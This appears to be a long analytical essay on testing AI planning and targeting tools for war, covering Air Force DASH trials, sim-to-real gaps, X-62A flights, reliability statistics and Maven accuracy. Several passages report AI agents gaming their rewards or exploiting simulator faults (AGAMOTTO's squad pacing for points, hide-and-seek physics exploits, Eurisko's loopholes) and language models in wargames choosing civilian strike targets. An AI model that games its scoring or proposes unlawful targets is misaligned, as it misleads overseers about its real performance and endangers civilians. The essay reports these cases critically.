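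The comparison is still useful, because staff in a real war will also be tired and face problems nobody trained them for. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software retained all of it and would probably keep this advantage outside the simulator. But a score of 48 percent on unfamiliar work is weak evidence of how well experienced planners do their usual job.

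The data was also unfamiliar to the staff, who normally work on classified networks with real performance figures for weapons. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organizers used unclassified approximations. The software had never been given the real data either, which makes the contest fairer, but DASH-3 therefore didn't show how the tools handle that data.

Ohlund said the company behind the 97 percent figure had standardized all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the guidance or the weapons data changed. Any comparison with the 19 minutes that people took should include the time this work takes.

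Picking the best of six tools could also easily inflate the winner's score. Suppose all six were equally good and got 85 percent of problems right in the long run. If each faced 20 independent problems, the highest score would average about 94 percent. Luck of this kind cannot explain a 49-point lead over people, but a buyer would still want to see the other five scores and whether the winning tool repeats its score on new problems.

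DASH-3 also barely tested the fault that Claude had described two months after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. Air Force simulations also have gaps well beyond weather. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, the service's head of studies and analysis, saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate".

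Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact, though the tools worked from a fixed set of documents, which makes hallucinations less likely. Even the best tool still made errors, and 3 percent of its plans failed.

The most useful comparison would be between people with the tool and people without it. The Air Force seems to have had this in mind when it asked, in a request for proposals reproduced by BidNet Direct, how fast and accurate the human-machine team would be, how many decisions it would miss and how confident the operator would feel. But the headline figures compare plans by software with plans by people, so they do not show whether a person choosing among the software's plans would do better than 97 percent, or would sometimes pick a bad one.

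Colonel Ohlund, who directed the trial, said that none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations and that none could replace human planners. The tools were meant to become components of a larger system, and drafting courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in battle management. An officer who cites the 97 percent as a reason to field a tool now is claiming more than Ohlund did.

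### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the 13 steps in a two-week trial called MASH. Software recommended what to do about a target, matched weapons to that action and drafted the supporting plan. Each simulation combined three tools from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

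Getting competing companies' software to work together in two weeks is an engineering achievement. The tools' accuracy also has to be measured in combination, because a tool that scores well with correct inputs may do worse when its inputs come from another tool. The published accounts include no accuracy figure for the three tools together. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

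The only number in Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, comes from one participant. Capt. Adam Sochia said that a tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could complete five or six in the same time with the tool. By then, the team had also had a week to get used to the problems. Sochia called the tool's options accurate, but Henley gives no error count.

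Another DASH followed in July, with a crew led by a Space Force member. The organizers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, which is a harder and more realistic test than fixed rules. They measured how the staff worked and how much mental effort the tools saved. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools freed up operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

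In the July account, Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for the trials, said that once a capability "is validated here", the Air Force can move it securely to the classified networks where people would use it in a war. But a good result in Las Vegas comes from stand-in data and a simulated battle. The classified networks would at least provide real data, so moving a tool there could begin its validation if testers treat the move as a test.

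### The Army's AGAMOTTO

A much smaller project shows how a simulator's score can diverge from the goals of the mission. Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point is developing a planning tool for leaders of small units, who often have little help and only a few hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes how the tool copies a mission into a combat simulator from the Tactical Assault Kit, a planning application that American forces already use. The tool can then simulate the leader's plan or search for a better one.

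The simulation could play through a plan at a basic level. A simulated squad followed the route its leader had drawn, which could help a leader estimate how long the movement would take. However, the soldiers in the simulation could not take cover inside buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery.

Corbett searched for new plans with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favors the ones that earn points. Two squads of about ten soldiers fought in a digital copy of a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. The friendly squad earned 5 points for completing its task of destroying the enemy, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed, with similar penalties for its own losses. It also earned 0.002 points for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy.

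Corbett trained five versions on a computer that cost $4,000 to $5,000. Each took less than four hours to train, within the six-hour limit for a useful planning tool.

| Version | Average reward | Enemies killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
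| No points for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

None of the versions met the standard for success. Only one killed anybody, and it had the second-lowest reward.

Corbett thinks the software settled too early on routes that were better than their close alternatives but not the best overall. But the scoring suggests that the squad may simply have learned that fighting was not worth the risk. A run could last 5,000 steps, so if the squad made one decision per step, it could earn up to 10 points just by approaching the enemy. Killing ten enemies and winning would earn 9.5 points and end the run. Moving away also lost less than half the points that moving closer earned, so the squad could even make a small net gain by pacing back and forth.

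Training looked successful from the rewards alone, but Corbett also counted the casualties and openly reported the failure. The next version may start from the leader's own plan and try to improve it. This sounds more promising, but Corbett has not tested it yet.

### Language models and unlawful targets

DASH graded plans on whether they were viable and tactically valid, but a plan can be both and still be illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of earlier crisis games to test whether general-purpose language models would choose unlawful or very harmful targets.

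Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each nation chose three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, divided equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

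| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six nations made about 252 choices in a full run. Picking at random from the menu would have produced around 42 civilian strikes, so all three models clearly avoided them most of the time. But a staff officer who recommended bombing a refugee camp once in every 250 decisions would soon be removed.

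The choice of model mattered more than the region. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, while the difference between Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. A force that replaces one model with another may therefore change how often its software proposes illegal actions, even if nothing else in the system changes.

The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The values are too rough to predict deaths in a real war, but the trend is a good reason not to test a planning model only on single questions.

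Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the menu with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that without human players the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The menu also labeled every target correctly. In a real war, a database might list a hospital as a barracks, and a model that never chose a target labeled civilian could still select it.

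## Why does success in a simulator not carry over to war?

The reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and how it performs in the world. It can be small, as when software trained in simulation flew a real fighter jet well. But the engineers could measure how the jet flew and correct their simulator after every flight. Nobody can do this for a war, where the outcome also depends on frightened people and an enemy trying to make the software fail.

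### Where simulated wars differ from real ones

Real sensors have faults that a simple simulator leaves out. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists several from air combat. Radar warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras lose aircraft that contrast too little with the sky. An aircraft that loses GPS must rely on inertial navigation, which often drifts by 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 kilometers) or more per hour. A planning tool that uses such an aircraft's reports could put a target on the wrong side of a village.

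Small faults in a simulator matter because machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Testers also have no underlying theory for predicting how a system will behave outside the conditions they tried. They may therefore learn little about how a system handles real images from good results on simulated ones that are slightly too clean.

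Jamming is harder to simulate than ordinary radio trouble because jammed messages fail together. Suppose a headquarters sends an order to five units, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the failures are independent, all five units miss the order once in 100,000 times. If a jammer covering the whole area causes the failures, all five miss it one time in ten. A simulator with the correct failure rate for every radio can still underestimate, by a factor of 10,000, the chance that every unit misses the order.

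This is already a practical problem. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) report that a drone could not link with a Navy ship and an AI guidance system failed under jamming, and that troops discovered these problems only after the systems were fielded. Both men used to direct the Pentagon's operational testing.

Friendly troops also tend to behave better in simulators than in life. They receive an order, understand it and carry it out at once. Some combat models include leadership, morale and training, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, but a modeler has to choose the values for them. A modeler can measure how fast a truck drives, but it's much harder to estimate how much a battalion will slow down after losing its commander, or whether a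 unit that has twice received a bad route from the software will follow the third.

Random error in a simulator doesn't represent deception well, because a deceptive enemy chooses which mistakes to cause. Suppose a program mistakes 2 percent of simulated trucks for missile launchers. An enemy who discovers that a certain tarpaulin causes the mistake can put one on every truck. The 2 percent error rate was accurate only for an enemy who wasn't trying to deceive the program.

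Enemies also adapt. If software always reroutes supplies over the next-nearest bridge, the enemy will eventually learn the pattern and wait there with a drone. This is a problem for automated planning, which usually predicts what the enemy will do and then scores friendly plans against that prediction in a wargame or simulation. Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can lead to plans that fail and put troops at greater risk.

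Even when developers train software against opponents that also learn, those opponents can use only the moves that the simulator contains. Much of the research also covers only part of what happens in war. For example, one-on-one fights dominate research on machine learning for air combat beyond visual range, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026).

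### Checking a simulator of war

Engineers validate a flight simulator by comparing it with flights of the real aircraft. A simulator of war is hard to validate this way because there are few wars to compare it with, and nobody can rerun one with a different plan. The next enemy will also differ from the last one. Even a model that perfectly reproduces the 2003 invasion of Iraq has not been tested against an army with cheap attack drones.

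Matching a past war is weaker evidence for a combat model than it seems, because the model has many adjustable settings. One modeler might reproduce a battle by giving the winners better artillery, and another by giving the losers worse morale. The two models could still make completely different predictions about what happens when the losers get new officers.

Modelers can validate parts of a war, such as how far a missile flies or how much fuel a tank burns, much more easily than a whole war, but even this can take years. The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment tests the fighter in combat scenarios that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage. Schmidt and Guertin write that its first developers underestimated the job, and the program abandoned their design and started again. The second version now sets the standard for simulators of this kind, but it became operational only after manufacturers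 had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the problems testers then found were more expensive to fix.

The F-35 simulator mostly has to get physics right, but wargames for whole campaigns also need people to make decisions. According to Air Combat Command, WarMatrix, a newer Air Force system, combines physics-based models with human judgment, and players in one event completed more than six moves that each covered 24 hours. The physics-based models can stop a player from flying a bomber farther than its fuel allows, but they can't show whether a real enemy commander would have made the same moves as the officer playing the enemy.

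### How small errors add up

A simulator that is almost right at every step can still be badly wrong about a long operation. Suppose the same software runs an operation in the simulator and in the world, starting from the same situation. At each of *H* steps, the software earns between 0 and 1 point. The simulator scores every situation correctly, and its only error is that it gets the probabilities of what happens next slightly wrong.

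Total variation measures this fault as the largest difference between any event's simulated and real probabilities, given the same situation and action. If the total variation is at most *e* = 0.01, an event with a 70 percent chance in the simulator has a real chance of 69 to 71 percent.

The possible error in the total score then follows in three steps:

- Before step *t*, the simulated and real operations have had *t* − 1 chances to diverge. Each time, the probability that they do is at most *e*, so the probability that they have diverged by step *t* is at most (*t* − 1)*e*.
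- Until they diverge, they earn the same points. Afterwards, their scores at any step can differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step *t* is therefore also at most (*t* − 1)*e*.
- Adding up all the steps gives *e*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*H* − 1)) = *e*·*H*(*H* − 1)/2.

For *e* = 0.01, the expected scores can differ by up to 0.78 points out of 13 over 13 steps, and by up to 49.5 points out of 100 over 100 steps. The possible error is more than 60 times as large in the longer operation, which has fewer than eight times as many steps.

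This is a worst case. Errors often cancel out, and operations recover from them. A convoy that leaves an hour late may still arrive before anyone runs out of fuel. The formula also somewhat overstates the maximum, because it adds up chances of diverging that partly overlap. Allowing for the overlap reduces the maximum for 100 steps from 49.5 points to 36.6.

But a single omission can cause an error that large. Suppose a headquarters has a 1 percent chance at each step of permanently losing its communications, after which it earns nothing. If the simulator leaves out this risk and everything else goes perfectly, it predicts 100 points, while the real average would be about 63.

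The bound is also useful only if *e* is known, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure *e* for a war. At *e* = 0.03, the formula allows an error of 148.5 points on a 100-point scale, so it no longer rules anything out.

### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Planning software usually compares many plans and recommends the one with the highest score, which tends to be a plan that the simulator overrates.

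Suppose 300 plans would each be worth exactly 70 points in reality. The simulator's scores are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 300 scores will be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, or 84 points. The staff will think they have found an outstanding plan, but it is no better than the other 299. If they had compared only three plans, the highest score would have been about 74. Both plan counts are realistic, since staff in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial wrote three plans while software wrote about 300 per problem.

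Real plans differ in quality, so a wide search does help. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top-scoring plan will be worth about 80 on average, much better than a typical plan. But it will score about 90, so a commander who relies on the score will still expect too much.

When errors in the scores come from luck in individual runs, the staff can rerun the best few plans and use only the new scores. This doesn't help if the simulator is consistently wrong. If the simulated radios always work, every new run will score plans that need constant radio contact too highly. Trying more plans makes it more likely that the software will find one that would fail without that contact.

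Learning software can also find faults that the simulator's designers didn't know about. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box toward the hiders, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to exploit errors in the physics to remove the ramps that the seekers needed.

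War games have loopholes as well. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed the fleet that won an American tournament of a science-fiction naval game in 1981, using a large number of ships that barely moved. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a strategy that included destroying its own ships. The game allowed this, but a real commander who did the same would risk the lives of the crews.

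### The software that flew a real jet

Air-combat software has crossed the reality gap much more successfully. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry that switched between several policies, each trained for a different part of a dogfight. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated matches. However, according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

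In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, over California. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take over. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the results in simulation, which the program's manager had expected.

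One of the developers, Shield AI, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights per day against a league of opponents that kept improving. To qualify for a live flight, an agent had to win more than 90 percent of its matches when it started on the attack and die in fewer than 10 percent when it started on the defensive. It also had to pass tests with real aircraft hardware on the ground.

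Even so, the agents' behavior in the air needed correcting. Experienced pilots quickly noticed that the agents closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, a fault that had not shown up in the simulated scores. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and flights immediately became safer and more precise.

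*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

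That is strong evidence that the software could fly and maneuver safely outside the simulator, but weaker evidence about its combat skill, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. In a war, the agent would also have to find its opponent with sensors. Search explains that in this test the opponent sent it the necessary data, which came to fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors might supply megabits per second.

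Later flights have closed part of that gap. In April 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). In the test Lockheed Martin (2026) describes, the sensor tracked a live T-38 jet and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position. Search's objection about sensors is therefore partly out of date. But the T-38 was a friendly aircraft, and The Aviationist doesn't report how many attempts failed.

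By July, an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 that the Air Force had fitted with a conversion kit. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed the program, praised the flights but said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in the confusion of war (DARPA, 2026).

### What a headquarters lacks

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that every lesson from the X-62A applies to every task one could give an autonomous system. This is plausible for lessons about how to test, such as starting with easy maneuvers and fixing faults before the next flight. But the X-62A's good results depended on conditions that a headquarters mostly lacks.

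| Condition | X-62A | Headquarters in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable behavior | Engineers know the F-16's physics well | Results depend on morale, misunderstandings and the enemy's intentions |
| Someone who can stop a mistake | A safety pilot can disengage the AI | An officer can cancel an order, but can't recall a shell |
| Repeated trials | 21 flights, with corrections in between | Each battle happens once |
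| Quick, clear results | Pilots see a bad maneuver at once | A bad decision may take days to show, among hundreds of others |

Measurable physics is probably the main reason success in a simulator carries over to flight but not to war. Search uses 13 equations to model the F-16's motion, and engineers can check them against any flight. There are no comparable equations for whether a brigade will hold a town. A safety pilot also needs an obvious sign that something is wrong. The X-62A's limits provided one, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. It is much less obvious when a campaign plan has gone wrong.

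Repetition was also expensive. *Search* attributes DARPA's progress to tens of millions of dollars, years of specialized work and hundreds of experts, all for one aircraft that mainly had to dogfight.

Some headquarters work comes closer to these conditions. Staff can compare forecast fuel use with actual use every day and correct the model. A good simulated result for that task deserves more confidence than one for a plan to encircle an army, even if the same company sells the tools for both.

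### Better simulators and better uses for them

Simulators are more reliable for rejecting plans than for choosing them. If a force runs out of fuel on perfect simulated roads, it will probably run out sooner on real ones. The Hoover Institution's *The Pentagon Needs Cheaper Mistakes* makes a similar case for digital twins, arguing that these detailed simulations of particular systems can expose bad investments before they become liabilities in battle.

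Developers can also vary the simulator's settings from run to run, such as an aircraft's weight, a sensor's error rate or the delay on a radio link, so that software can't rely on any one value being right. Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School tried randomized simulations in a project called Have Remy, which trained agents to evade missiles. The project aimed to show that skills from simplified, randomized simulations would transfer to live flights, according to the magazine Aerospace America.

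The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the agents practiced in billions of simulated missions before students flew them through more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Lockheed calls the transfer robust, but test points are planned trials, so the number of them doesn't measure how often an agent would have escaped. The missiles were presumably simulated, since people were aboard the aircraft.

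Varying the settings works best when developers know roughly how much each one varies in reality. Suppose plan A scores 90 points with working radios but 40 under jamming, while plan B scores 75 and 70. Plan A has the higher average only if jamming occurs in fewer than a third of the runs, so the choice of plan depends on how much jamming the developers expect. An officer who sees only the recommendation won't know that it rests on their guess. Varying the settings also can't prepare software for a trick that nobody thought to include.

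Another remedy is to feed real results back into the simulator. During Have Remy, engineers recreated the AI's real behavior in simulation, corrected the software and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* calls this cycle "fly-fix-fly". The students also gave feedback on programs that monitor how closely an agent's live performance matches its performance in simulation. In a headquarters, such a monitor could warn staff that the war no longer resembles the agent's training.

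A headquarters could also borrow a method from self-driving cars. The National Academies committee describes developers who save the data from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. Staff could record every case in which they overrule the software, and modelers could examine who was right. But this record would miss the bad recommendations that staff follow. And if the data come from exercises, the simulator will reflect how troops behave when their lives are not under threat from an enemy.

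The Pentagon's main effort of this kind is Ender's Foundry. The Department of War (2026) made it one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy in January, to connect simulation more closely to development and operations. According to Stanley, the project is also meant to develop new tactics from exercise data and improve how people and machines work together, and DARPA is a partner.

Feeding exercise data into the simulator should make it more accurate for tactics that forces already practice. There is little or no data on new tactics, and they are also where a wide search is most likely to find plans that work only in the simulator. Stanley did not say how the project would check for this. A sensible check would be to use the simulator to predict how a new tactic will do in an exercise, before anyone tries it, and to publish how often the predictions are right.

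Schmidt and Guertin warn that small modeling errors can produce "rosy outcomes" that do not hold up in combat. They recommend testing and accrediting simulation tools as rigorously as the systems those tools evaluate. They expect simulation to become indispensable, but they consider the automated tools for realistic testing little more than prototypes. In their view, the Pentagon cannot replace live trials with simulation until it has much better reason to trust its models.

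## Can exercises or combat supply the missing evidence?

Exercises and wars involve real radios, real weather and tired people, so they can reveal faults that a simulator leaves out. But there are far too few exercises to prove that a serious error is rare, and a war seldom shows which decisions were wrong. Exercises are much better for measuring frequent errors, and the few accuracy figures for fielded systems suggest that measuring those alone would be very useful.

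### How many trials does it take?

Suppose a targeting program fails with the same probability *p* on every decision, and its failures are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the value that would have made such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

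The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure. If each exercise produces 500 scored decisions, that means 60 exercises, or 30 years at two a year. A single failure raises the total to about 95 exercises. The software also has to stay the same throughout, but the Army revised its version of Maven every 90 days.

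A standard of one failure in 10,000 decisions is not excessive. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and at that rate a program that just met the standard would fail about once every ten hours.

Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not solve the problem either. For one experimental program, the paper estimates that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

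The same calculation gives a much shorter testing time for software that receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives only one input a day in real use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Planning software for a headquarters is somewhat like this. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program.

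Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisiting their paper from the early 1990s. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that scores each answer. For a war plan, the oracle is usually a simulator of war, so a longer test still leaves open whether the simulator matches real war, which live trials were supposed to settle.

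Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

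The second calculation suggests that a headquarters can use exercises to measure a program's failure rate if the program fails often. To estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. Cars need billions of miles to cause 96 deaths, but a program that picks the wrong target one time in ten will make about 96 errors in 960 decisions, which two exercises can supply.

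In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where this is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### What earlier evidence can contribute

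Testers usually have some prior knowledge of a program, which may include how engineers built it, how its parts performed in the laboratory and how similar programs did in service. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) calculated how such knowledge affects the amount of driving required. The 275 million miles fall to 69 million if engineers are 90 percent confident beforehand that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but rise to 476 million if they are only 10 percent confident.

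The same method works for a targeting program that has to fail less than once in 10,000 decisions:

- The engineers start with some confidence θ that the program is far better than required and fails at most once in a million decisions. The odds that they are right are θ/(1 − θ).
- If they are wrong, the method assumes the case that is hardest to detect, a program that only just misses the requirement.
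- The better program is slightly more likely to get each decision right. If *p* is the required limit and ε is the hoped-for rate, each clean decision multiplies the odds by about e^(*p* − ε).
- Being 95 percent confident means having odds of 19 to 1. The engineers therefore need *n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(*p* − ε) clean decisions.

| Confidence beforehand | Clean decisions needed | Exercises with 500 decisions each |
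|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | about 7,500 | 15 |
| 50 percent | about 29,700 | 60 |
| 10 percent | about 51,900 | 104 |

Strong earlier evidence could therefore reduce the number of exercises needed by 45, but the engineers need a good reason to be 90 percent confident. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle whatever the learning software does. A targeting program could have a similar safeguard, such as a check that blocks every location on the no-strike list. Engineers could verify that check very thoroughly, but it would not protect a school missing from the list.

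Zhao and colleagues also mention simulation as a possible source of confidence. That is reasonable if testers have validated the simulator for this purpose. Otherwise, engineers who use its results in the formula are assuming much of what the exercises were supposed to prove.

The calculation also treats the failure rate as constant. A program that is excellent in the desert and poor in the jungle has a different failure rate in each, and 7,500 decisions without a failure in the California desert would not reveal how often it fails in the jungle.

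### What exercises leave out

Exercises have a great advantage over combat because the organizers can know where every vehicle is, so they can count the targets the software missed as well as the ones it got wrong.

However, the opposing side in an exercise is playing a role. It follows safety rules, can use only the equipment it has managed to borrow, and isn't fighting to survive. Planners can imitate the tricks they know about, but as Schmidt and Guertin put it, "no test fully anticipates a wily opponent".

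Armed forces also hold back some radar settings and jamming techniques in peacetime, known as wartime reserve modes, so that nobody can prepare for them. The first day of a war may therefore bring signals that aren't in any training data or exercise. Spending more on exercises can't fix this, because the other side decides when to reveal its methods.

Casualties are also hard to imitate. Organizers can declare half the analysts dead and send them out of the room, but the others know their colleagues are unharmed. In a war, the remaining staff might be frightened, grieving and short of sleep, and might rely on the software far more than they did in the exercise. Or they might check it more carefully, because a mistake could kill someone. An exercise can't easily show which will happen.

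The scale of exercises and tests depends partly on money. Schmidt and Guertin write that large joint exercises are expensive and hard to organize, and that the services often cut them to save time or money. DOT&E turned to the Joint Simulation Environment for its F-35 tests because it could not create dense enough enemy defenses in open-air tests.

Testers can also combine the two methods. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes how they fed simulated targets into live Patriot batteries, so that real crews using real equipment faced a full-scale attack. This is a good way to find out whether the crew and computers can handle the load. But the attack still depended on what the testers expected an enemy to do.

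### What a war records

A war has a real enemy and enough decisions, but Stanley's May 2026 statement to Congress about the Iran campaign gave no error rate. Stanley said the campaign had settled whether the software works and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. The supporting figures included an eight-fold rise in daily AI data use and a drop in the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours.

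Computers record speed and volume automatically. Correctness is much harder to establish in a war than in an exercise:

| Question | Exercise | War |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the decision take? | In the log | In the log |
| Did the force strike the right target? | The organizers know | Analysts judge from images and other intelligence |
| Did it strike a wrong target? | The organizers know | Known if somebody investigates |
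| Did it miss a target? | The organizers know | Known if the target later fires or somebody finds it |
| Did the software cope with a real enemy? | Not tested | Partly visible |

Suppose 2 percent of 13,000 strikes, or 260, hit the wrong thing, but investigators examine only one in ten of these. The record will contain 26 errors, an apparent error rate of 0.2 percent. A strike that kills many civilians, like the one on the school in Minab, attracts attention. A strike on an empty truck that the software misidentified as a launcher might never attract any, especially if the damage report records only that the target was destroyed.

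Undercounting is common even in peacetime. Kalra and Paddock give a figure of 190 reported car crashes per 100 million miles and an estimate of 382 with unreported crashes included, even though police and insurers keep track of crashes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none. The same question applies to a targeting system with few known errors.

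Missed targets are even harder to count. If the software misses a launcher that never fires, the force may never learn it was there. It could destroy every target on its list even though the list omitted half the launchers.

Strike counts can also distract from whether the strikes achieved anything, since hitting more targets faster does not by itself win a war. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Jon Bateman, who used to work at the Pentagon, compares strike counts to the body counts of earlier wars.

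A better way to use combat would be to audit a random sample of strikes. If investigators thoroughly examined 300 of the 13,000 strikes and found no wrong targets, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 percent, a much stronger result than any figure in Stanley's statement. The force would have to choose the strikes at random because the ones with the best video are probably also the ones where identification was easiest. Investigators could also search a random sample of images in which the software marked nothing.

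Combat is nevertheless an excellent way to improve software. CSET, the Georgetown center that published *Beyond Targeting*, recommends deploying decision-support tools to command centers during real operations, partly because engineers get feedback and users gain experience. Early in the war in Ukraine, Maven's models were not ready for snow or for the tanks they had to find, a problem that an exercise in North Carolina would probably not have revealed so quickly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told Bateman that the Americans gathered new images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv and had the models retrained overnight.

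Retraining may well have improved the model, but it also produced a new one whose performance had not yet been measured.

### Published accuracy figures

Little public information exists about Maven's accuracy. According to Lawfare, the program has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. The available figures come mostly from journalists, who give few details of how the military scored the results.

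| System | Date | Reported accuracy | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | December 2017 | About 80 percent | Drone video, a week into combat trials |
| Maven | Not given | 70 percent in Afghanistan, 30 percent in the Philippines | Not explained |
| Maven | Reported February 2024 | About 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts | Tests, with few details public |
| Lavender | October 2023 | 90 percent | Manual check of several hundred names |

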